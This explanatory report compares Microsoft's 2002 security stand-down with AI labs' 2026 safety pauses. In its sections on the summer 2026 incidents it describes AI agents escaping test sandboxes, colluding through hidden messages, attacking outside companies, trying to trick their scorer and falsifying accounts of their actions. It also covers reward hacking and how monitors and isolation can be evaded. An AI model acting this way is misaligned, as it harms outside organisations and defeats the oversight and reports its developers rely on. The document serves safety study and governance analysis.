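# Reorganising an industry around an urgent technical hazard, and making safety the governing purpose of AI labs

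## What it means to reorganise around a hazard

Most companies handle technical danger through standing arrangements such as a safety department, scheduled tests and an annual budget. Occasionally a firm or a whole industry decides that these are too slow for a particular hazard, and temporarily shifts people, money and authority towards it. Such a shift is a mobilisation. Microsoft mobilised in 2002, when it stopped work on Windows to repair its security. Businesses and governments did so before the year 2000 to correct the dates in their software, as did American nuclear operators after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 2026 several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) moved staff to safety work and delayed models, after AI systems under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations. A more ambitious proposal is to make safety the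 permanent purpose of an AI company, so that it prevails when it conflicts with growth.

### Mobilisations and ordinary safety programmes

A mobilisation differs from an ordinary safety programme in four ways. First, normal work stops, at least in the teams closest to the hazard. A planned halt in which those same staff look for faults and repair them is called a stand-down. Second, staff move into safety work from other jobs. Third, somebody gains the authority to hold back a product that colleagues want to ship. Fourth, the teams must meet exit criteria, which are conditions set in advance, before they return to their previous work.

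The marks matter because a safety department usually finds faults in systems that other people wrote, then waits for those people, who have their own launch dates, to repair them. A stand-down removes the competing launch date. Without authority over products, safety staff can only advise. Exit criteria keep teams from drifting back to new features once management's attention has moved on, and assure the rest of the firm that the halt will end. A company that announces a safety push without changing its staffing or release dates has not mobilised.

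Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its own drive in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That spring, about 150 product engineers changed jobs, most work on new features paused, and each team had exit criteria to meet. Most teams had met theirs by early summer. But a team can write exit criteria only for hazards it has thought of, and the drive had largely left out the tests that outside firms ran on Anthropic's models, which is where the trouble turned out to be.

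### What sets one off

Mobilisations have three kinds of trigger:

- An accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led American nuclear operators to set up their own inspection institute before the year was out.
- A credible warning. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them.
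- A fixed deadline. Software that stored years as two digits was going to misread 1 January 2000, and nobody could postpone the date.

An accident settles the argument about whether the danger is real, but only after some harm is done. A warning comes earlier, but people can dispute it or miss it. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that before OpenAI's models attacked another company, the ChatGPT maker failed to act on several signs that the models were escaping their test environments. Deadlines are the easiest to organise around, since every manager can count back from the same day.

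As of 2026, the AI industry has had accidents and warnings, but it has no deadline. One firm's accident can also be a warning to another. Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI had disclosed what its models had done. The closest thing to a deadline is a forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI systems could be capable of taking over much of the internet's machinery. Nobody can plan backwards from a worry like this as programmers did from the year 2000.

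### Where a hazard can arise in a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all run one. The work starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns from a mass of text and other data. The model's learning is stored as model weights, a very large set of numbers that is enough to run a copy of the model. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in software settings called environments, and a scoring program rewards success. Staff and outside contractors then test what the model can do, including dangerous things such as hacking, and check its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend. Finally, the lab releases the model to customers, usually with added safeguards such as filters that block harmful requests.

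The danger from an AI model can begin months before release, unlike the danger from a faulty car. During reinforcement learning, a model may discover that cheating earns the reward more easily than doing the task, which is known as reward hacking, and the training then strengthens the habit. Anthropic tested how far this can go by deliberately training a model on 80 of the company's own environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is a company's study of its own products, and the simulations involved no real targets, but it links a defect in training to conduct that looks much like the real incidents of that summer.

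Evaluation is itself hazardous. To find out what a model can do, testers switch off some of the safeguards that customers would meet, then run this least guarded version of the newest model thousands of times on tasks that reward persistence and breaking into systems. Labs also use unreleased models internally, on their own code and computers. Meanwhile, the weights sit on the lab's servers, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. A rule that applies only at release therefore comes too late to address several of these hazards.

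### The incidents of summer 2026

The most serious case happened entirely before release. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a set of hacking exercises, called ExploitGym, on several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents (copies of a model that each work through a task on their own) got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials. They then gained administrator control of one computing cluster in OpenAI's own research systems before a security alert on 19 July exposed them. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since a training run in May.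 An internal team saw some of these messages late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp their significance.

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, the AI evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible exercises. They wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, which seems to have motivated them more than stealing answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway. Some risked failing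 their own exercise to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, agents falsified small details of their own actions. None of this helped the agents, because the scorer did not perform the check they were trying to defeat, as OpenAI later found.

The review is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July. It is much weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is or where it came from, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out those questions, along with whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records, and described those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders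 in had affected some of their drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

Other labs then disclosed breaches by their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. An outside testing firm, Irregular, ran the environment. The instructions told the models that it was not connected to the internet, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, another noticed the signs but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during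 testing* (2026) also attributed to a configuration error, whereas OpenAI's agents had found their own way out. Google confirmed in September, after a newspaper report, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google had seen no need to announce this because the model had stopped each time before doing further damage.

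How much the industry needs to reorganise depends on what kind of failure these events were. A team can correct a faulty network setting in days without disturbing anyone else, but correcting a disposition that a model acquired in training means changing the process on which the whole business depends. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later it still blamed operational security, but added two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but still urged every frontier lab to act as if the attack had happened to it. He was extrapolating from these agents to more capable ones with the same faults. The incidents establish that the faults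 exist, but not how fast agents will become more capable.

### Safety as a constraint and safety as the purpose

A lab that takes the hazard seriously can treat safety as either a constraint or its governing purpose. A safety constraint is a condition the company must meet while it pursues some other aim, such as growth. A governing purpose is the aim that decides what the company does when its aims conflict. Suppose a lab has finished a model that would earn $200 million a month, but the model has failed one alignment test because it sometimes fakes a result and reports success when a task has no solution.

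Where safety is a constraint, managers check the lab's safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. If the rules do not cover this test, the model ships. Otherwise, engineers look for the quickest acceptable way to pass. They train the model further on unsolvable tasks, or add a monitor that catches faked results. After two weeks the model passes and goes on sale, and the delay has cost $100 million. Nobody has broken a rule, but everyone else has carried on building the next model, and the environments that taught this one to fake results may still be in use. The extra training may have removed the habit, or it may have taught the model to fake results in ways that the test does not detect.

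In a lab where safety is the governing purpose, managers first examine how the lab's way of making models led to the failure. They trace it to faulty environments, withdraw those environments, and retrain from a point before the habit appeared. They also delay the next model, because it would have learned from the same material. This takes three months and costs $600 million. Even after the model passes the test, the lab may withhold it if the staff cannot explain why it passed.

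Putting safety first does not settle the second lab's decision as firmly as the example suggests, although that lab does look safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can pull its rivals towards better practice, and that it has more influence when it is in the lead; he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A manager who sincerely put safety first could use the argument about influence to release the model now, keep the lead and spend the income on research. An outsider would find it hard to tell this reasoning from an ordinary wish for revenue. Constraints are easier to verify, since an auditor can check whether a model passed a test. A strict, independently enforced constraint might even produce the same three-month delay. The two approaches differ when the rules don't cover a new hazard, or when the company that wrote the rules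 can rewrite them.

A mobilisation lies between the two. It temporarily makes safety the deciding aim for the teams involved. Once they meet the exit criteria, they return to the company's usual aims.

### What the evidence has to answer

A lab that stops alone falls behind competitors that carry on. In November 2026, Anthropic imposed a six-week delay on itself without any incident to prompt it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that such a delay is substantial when only a few months often separate the leading American labs. If rivals acted together, they would be attempting what is usually called pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which its managers can decide on themselves, from pacing across the field, which requires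 coordination between government and industry and a way for each lab to verify what the others are doing.

Another question is whether the change lasts after people forget the accident and the reassigned engineers return to their products. If good intentions do wear off, can law, ownership or an outside inspector hold a company to its decision after its managers come to regret it?

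## How Microsoft stopped Windows development to fix security

Microsoft's 2002 halt to Windows development is the best documented mobilisation by a single company. More than two decades have passed, long enough to see what the halt achieved and whether its effects lasted.

### The worms of 2001 and Gates's memo

In 2001 Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's products. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without human help. Code Red got in through Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server, by exploiting a buffer overrun. In this common programming error, software accepts more data than it has room for, so an attacker can overwrite adjacent memory and run their own code. eWeek put the number of computers Code Red infected at more than 300,000. Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, recalled in a collection of staff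 memories the company published in 2022 that the worms led some customers to rethink their use of IIS.

Microsoft already had a small team, the Secure Windows Initiative, that trained product groups and helped them review their code. Howard thought it worked well but could not reach enough people. In the autumn of 2001, the group finishing .NET, a new set of tools for building software, found several security bugs shortly before release. It paused development, trained everybody in security and looked for more bugs. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, said in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that his team used the .NET halt as the model for one in Windows. The .NET halt had involved between one and two thousand people, while the Windows halt involved close to nine thousand and covered a larger and partly older body of code. Senior managers approved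 the Windows plan in December.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, sent his memo to all employees on 15 January 2002. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces it in full. Gates told staff that when they faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". His wider programme, Trustworthy Computing, also covered privacy and reliability, and he made it the highest priority for all the company's work. He promised intensive reviews in the Windows division over the coming months but did not order a halt in the memo, although eWeek later reported that he had told everyone in the company to stop. Microsoft's engineers had designed the stand-down and rehearsed it on a smaller product before the memo went out, and Gates gave them the authority to do it at full scale.

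Customers had reason to be sceptical. Fisher (2002), in *Gates*, pointed out that Microsoft had announced two security programmes in the previous year and had always gone back to putting ease of use first. But Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought the third attempt was more likely to succeed, because it came from the top executive and was the first to apply to every product group.

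### Two months without new code

The security team spent January preparing for ordinary work to stop on 1 February. They wrote training materials and a list of checks that each piece of code had to pass, and built a database in which an individual developer would sign off each file in Windows. In the last week of January, about four instructors trained 8,500 people in ten sessions in a room that held 950. Developers, testers and program managers (who write the specifications for features) took separate courses.

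Teams started with threat models, which set out what an attacker might want from a component, how the attacker could reach it, and what stood in the way. They used these models to decide where to look first, based on how exposed each component was and how badly it could fail. For example, Windows came with a large amount of sample code for outside programmers to copy. None of it ran as part of Windows, but Lipner's team gave it the highest priority because a flaw in a sample would spread to every product built from it. Developers then reviewed code while testers attacked it. Other staff looked for features that Windows could leave switched off or run with fewer privileges, so that an attacker who broke into one would gain less.

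The conditions for restarting Windows development depended more on finding flaws than on fixing them. By the end of March the engineers had made some design changes, understood what else they needed to do, and had started to fix the flaws they had found. They went back to normal development to write and test the remaining changes. The groups responsible for other products, including the database SQL Server, the mail server Exchange and the Office programs, each halted development for one to two months between March and July.

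Customers first noticed the changes in the default settings. Microsoft (2003) reported that it had switched off or reduced more than 30 settings in the forthcoming Windows Server 2003, including IIS, which customers now had to install deliberately. One chief information officer asked Microsoft for a tool that would turn everything back on. When asked what Microsoft should fix first, customers had consistently named its patches, the small updates that repair flaws in software already in use.

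Published figures disagree on how long the halt lasted. Most accounts rest on an email that Gates sent to customers on 18 July 2002, archived on the KCLUG mailing list (KCLUG, 2002). Gates wrote that the halt stopped the work of more than 8,500 engineers, cost more than $100 million, and lasted nearly twice the 30 days Microsoft had expected. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002), written during the halt, also reports the one-month plan. Six months after Gates's email, Microsoft described the length as "more than two months". *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) put it at 10 to 12 weeks. Two months is the best supported figure, because Lipner gave both a start and a finish, and he and Howard repeated the figure in *Inside the Windows security push* (2003).

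Some of the other discrepancies are easier to explain:

- **People.** A conference slide from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, has 7,000 programmers stopping work, but it cites a newspaper article published two weeks before the halt began. Microsoft's later figure of more than 11,000 covers everyone it trained, including staff outside Windows.
- **Money.** The headline of Washington Technology's *Microsoft spent $1 million on Windows' security study* (2002) is wrong by a factor of a hundred, as the article beneath it shows. The $200 million that Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, cited in April 2003, according to MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003), was for the Trustworthy Computing investment in the new server system.
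- **Date.** Olavsrud (2002), in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, places Gates's instruction in January 2001, a year too early.

The $100 million comes to about $12,000 for each of the 8,500 engineers, roughly what two months of their pay might have cost. The total therefore probably leaves out any income Microsoft lost by releasing its next server system later.

### Turning the halt into a routine

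A company can't stop work for two months whenever someone finds a new kind of flaw, so Microsoft created the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of compulsory security steps throughout each product's development. Lipner and Howard (2005) explained in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the 2002 halts had compressed work that teams should have been doing all along into a few weeks. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, senior leaders authorised the new process in about 2004.

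At the start of a project, a central security team assigns an adviser, who tells the product team which milestones and exit criteria it must meet. Designers write threat models for each component. While programmers write the code, automated tools scan it for known kinds of error, and other tools feed the program malformed data to see whether it breaks (fuzzing). Once the product is functionally complete, the team repeats the 2002 push on a smaller scale, covering old code as well as new. The central team then conducts a Final Security Review, two to six months before the product is finished.

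Microsoft made the process mandatory for software that handles personal data, runs in organisations or connects to a network. Howard stressed in eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* that the order came from Gates and Ballmer. Engineers on these products also had to take security training every year. Exemptions included stand-alone games for very young children.

No product subject to the process could ship without a final review, and the reviewers came from outside the group whose work they judged. This made permanent the third mark of a mobilisation, authority over release. Lipner and Howard described the review as "not simply a pass/fail exercise". It was meant to show the product team and top management how well the software would withstand attack, and to send the team back to an earlier stage if the same kinds of flaw kept turning up. They credited the first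 such review with significant changes to the default settings of Windows Server 2003, but gave no example of a product that it had stopped. The review could influence a release, but they do not establish that the reviewers could veto one against management's wishes.

The security team ranked threat modelling as the most effective step, because it prevents flaws that bug counts never record. Lipner and Howard labelled this ranking anecdotal. They had a low opinion of penetration testing, in which experts attack a nearly finished product, as a way of making software secure. If the test found many flaws, they argued, the earlier steps had failed, and fixing only those flaws would leave the cause in place.

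### Whether Windows became safer

The main evidence is a count of security bulletins, the notices that Microsoft publishes when it fixes flaws in a product that is already on sale. In early 2004 Microsoft compared products over equal periods:

| Product | Period compared | Without the new process | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
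| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The Windows row covers only bulletins that Microsoft rated "critical" or "important". The "important" rating did not exist when Windows 2000 came out, so Microsoft rated the old bulletins retroactively. It defended this in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) as applying the same rules to both systems. That was the right way to compare them, but it meant that the ratings for both came from a company with an interest in the result. Microsoft later counted 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for its successor, eWeek reported, a fall of about three-fifths rather than more than three-quarters.

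The number of bulletins can fall for reasons other than fewer flaws. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows security, explained in RCPmag's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) that Microsoft fixed some flaws inside larger updates without a bulletin, so he did not trust the totals. The totals had risen from 60 in 2001 to 72 in 2002, the year of the halt. The count also depends on how hard outsiders look, and a newly released server system with few users may attract less attention than an established one. The comparisons for SQL Server and Exchange each cover one product before and after an update, but the number of new flaws found in an ageing product may fall anyway once people have found the easy ones.

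Even a perfect count of flaws would not measure the harm they cause. In the comparison with Windows 2000, one bulletin out of nine was for the flaw that let the Blaster worm spread between Windows computers in August 2003. The flaw was a buffer overrun in a component that lets programs on different machines communicate. Windows Server 2003 had the same flaw, though Microsoft's engineers had just spent two months searching its code. Microsoft had issued a patch in July, but many users had not installed it.

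Microsoft responded by diverting staff a second time, moving developers from the next version of Windows, code-named Longhorn, to Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004 that switched on a firewall by default. Lipner and Howard reported that changes already planned for this update blocked a significant number of the flaws that outside researchers had found in earlier versions. This is somewhat better evidence than the bulletin counts because it tests the new defences against known flaws, although it again comes from the people who designed the process.

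The new methods probably reduced serious flaws in the products that used them. The number of flaws fell in three products, and the fall is too large for the choice of period alone to explain. The figures cannot show how much of it was due to the two-month halt, because Windows Server 2003 also benefited from the final review, safer default settings and an improved compiler (the program that turns source code into software). Lipner and Howard thought it premature to make conclusive claims.

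### The priority fades, and a second drive begins

A central Trustworthy Computing group managed this work for 12 years, until Microsoft split it up in 2014. Scott Charney, who led the group, moved with his team into the division that built cloud services, while privacy staff went to engineering and legal groups. He defended the change in Microsoft's *Looking Forward*, emphasising that he had designed it and that his team kept company-wide responsibility for the Security Development Lifecycle. He argued that Microsoft had developed its security process for boxed software that shipped every three years, and that online services needed security staff closer to the engineers because they change constantly. His argument was reasonable, but the change also put the people responsible for security across the company in one of the divisions whose products they oversaw.

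In the summer of 2023, attackers working for the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, using a stolen signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm users' identities. CIO Dive reported that they took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government's panel for major cyber incidents, investigated and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces the Board's main conclusions, that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. According to GeekWire, Microsoft still did not know exactly how the attackers had obtained the key when the Board finished its work.

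The Board quoted Gates's 2002 memo at length, concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos", and urged its leaders to consider putting security ahead of new features again. The reorganisation of 2014 does not fully explain the failure, because it happened nine years before the intrusion and the hazard had also changed. A company can keep a security routine as official policy while the routine covers less and less of what the company does. The engineers of 2002 were looking for programming errors in software that customers would run on their own machines, whereas in 2023 Microsoft failed to protect a key in a service that it ran itself.

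Microsoft had announced a new drive, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board reported. Microsoft's *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025) puts the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, four times the number who stopped work in 2002. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the company's claim that this is the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft did not halt development of its core products as it had in 2002. The new drive has moved a great deal of labour to security but left the competing launch dates in place.

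Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the fourth and latest account of the initiative's results, reports that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete, and twelve have made significant progress. The previous report covered 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*, so if the list has not changed, ten are in none of these groups. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that sign-in methods that resist phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords) now protect 99.97% of the company's user-device pairs. Microsoft has also removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, and more than 99% of full-time employees have completed compulsory training.

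These are real changes of the kind that would make an intrusion harder, but Microsoft chose the measures and reported the results. The results mostly show how widely the company has applied its controls. An outside team could test whether the controls would stop a capable attacker by trying to break in.

### What made the halt possible

Gates's authority was probably indispensable. Howard later wrote for Microsoft that big changes in a large software company happen only when the boss says they must. Lipner likewise doubted that every development group would have concentrated on security without the company-wide initiative. The events of 2001 support them, because the security team already had the expertise and a working model but could reach only a few groups at a time. But such authority belongs to a person, and Gates gave up the chairmanship in February 2014, a few months before Microsoft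 reorganised the group he had created. The two events may be unrelated, but by then it was up to other managers to maintain the priority Gates had set.

Microsoft could also delay Windows for two months while its engineers were in training, with little risk of losing many customers to a rival. A US appeals court had confirmed in 2001 that the company held a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. It faced more competition in web servers, where the worms had done their damage and customers could more easily leave, so it was still under pressure to act.

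The defect was unusually well suited to a stand-down. Worms had shut down customers' machines, so nobody at Microsoft had to persuade them that the danger was real. Engineers could also find the defect, because a buffer overrun sits in a particular file and a trained developer can recognise it. A manager can then ask for a signature when the file is clean. The engineers knew what they were looking for, although Blaster showed that they could still miss it.

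Gates justified putting security first on commercial grounds, telling staff that if Microsoft failed at it, people would not be willing or able to use the company's other work. Cooper believed that Gates was sincere but saw a culture still driven by marketing. He complained that Microsoft had released an update tool for businesses without a way to check what it had installed, then told customers to wait for the next version of Windows. In 2002 better security mostly helped sales, so the halt is weak evidence of what a company will do when the two conflict. The Board's 2024 findings are better evidence. The Board traced the intrusion to a series of decisions Microsoft made while building up its cloud business, which together showed a corporate culture that no longer prioritised investment in security.

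## What AI labs moved, paused and delayed in 2026

Microsoft stopped work on one product and restarted it about two months later. In 2026 the AI labs instead paused parts of their work, at different stages and for overlapping periods. These pauses are easy to confuse with one another. Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers, for example, began in April, before anybody knew that a Claude model had broken into a real organisation, so it did not begin as a response to the July incidents.

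### Anthropic's two drives in the spring

In February, during reinforcement learning on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding too many caveats to its answers because this earned a reward meant for honesty. Staff noticed early, so Anthropic had to discard only three days of training. It changed the training environments and resumed from a saved copy of the model that had not yet learned these habits.

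By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Developers read this reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and training on it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software behind them, while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

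Anthropic froze changes to the training material, a smaller step than halting training. The 10% is a share of environments, so it doesn't measure how much of any model's learning the faults affected. The clean-up was also incomplete. Human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for too long.

The company-wide security drive with exit criteria, which also began in early April, was meant to protect Anthropic's own systems. The security team had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that staff were using autonomous agents on a scale the existing access controls had not been designed for. The drive took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Besides the product engineers, some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Among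 other things, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating.

Of the labs' actions in 2026, this drive most resembles Microsoft's in 2002, because feature work stopped and each team knew what it had to finish. But Microsoft's engineers were searching the product that had harmed customers, whereas most of Anthropic's reassigned engineers were securing the systems around the models. The faults that shape a model's conduct were in the training environments. Anthropic suspects that its work on those environments prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in that work contributed to the incidents that did occur.

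### Anthropic's pauses after July

After discovering the three breaches, Anthropic stopped outside firms' hacking tests on its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on those models for several weeks. In its 31 August account of these measures, Anthropic does not mention a pause in pretraining.

During the pause, engineers built a classifier, a program that monitors a model as it works and blocks attempts to probe or escape the test environment. It then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the classifier for reinforcement learning to avoid training the model to evade it. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor detects misbehaviour, training will favour any misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

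Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to new practices. Testers should normally run the model without internet access, check the isolation before each evaluation, and have the model try to escape beforehand under close supervision. They should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for a way around it. Prompts should forbid the model from using the internet rather than tell it that there is no connection. In Anthropic's own incidents, the models were falsely told that there was no connection, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they attacked were real.

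By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation were running again and most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed off pending manual review or a better classifier. Yet Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. The two accounts can both be true if Anthropic was referring to a complete halt in training its latest models, not to closing particular environments and tests.

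### The measures of 30 November

Amodei announced in an essay of 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The delay therefore depends partly on results, as it would under exit criteria, but the report does not specify a test that Anthropic has to pass.

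By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Mathur also lists highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, a plan to replace outside software with in-house code, and a safety check on major new algorithms before the company uses them in training.

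Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without a breakdown by severity, the total is weak evidence about safety. Amodei said the number was representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry, in which case it partly reflects how good those tools have become.

News reports differ on how broadly Anthropic held back new models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says the company postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Entrepreneur's narrower account fits the facts better, because Scripps News also reports that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates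 to Mythos and Fable, its top product lines. Amodei described the delays as costly.

In the most novel measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capability before using it in research meant to make future systems more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

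Security, alignment and safety work is exempt from the two-week wait once the company has cleared the model for internal use. This lets the newest model help with the problems the wait is meant to leave time for, but the company has to distinguish this work from other research. Anthropic's own spring clean-up shows why that is difficult. An engineer who repairs a faulty training environment removes an opportunity to cheat, which is alignment work, but the repair also gives the next model better material to learn from. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during the two weeks, so the company gives up only the new model's advantage over the old one.

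### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first stoppage went further than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, immediately after the Hugging Face incident. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

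On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached "Critical", the level in its safety framework for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing the release of one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

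When OpenAI described these measures publicly on 18 August, the two-week pause had ended, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing. Many other workloads remained off until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research.

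OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. On 3 September, 27 days after the warning about Astra, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. The run that OpenAI had paused was for future versions, so the pause did not in itself delay GPT-6 Astra.

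The new safeguards did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore started on about 20 September, little more than three weeks after the large run had restarted.

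OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains how the company prepared to restart. OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to pass messages between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate, as the agents in the July attack had done. OpenAI fixed the faults, tightened its network restrictions and reported the open-source flaws to the software's maintainers. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use undetected by its monitors.

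Outsiders can confirm part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions and a public record of the flaw. Outsiders have less assurance about OpenAI's internal repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

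OpenAI also held back a finished successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September, after OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed the model as held back. The halt is stronger evidence of a change in priorities than the August pauses, because OpenAI gave up the use of a new product and did not merely prepare to release one.

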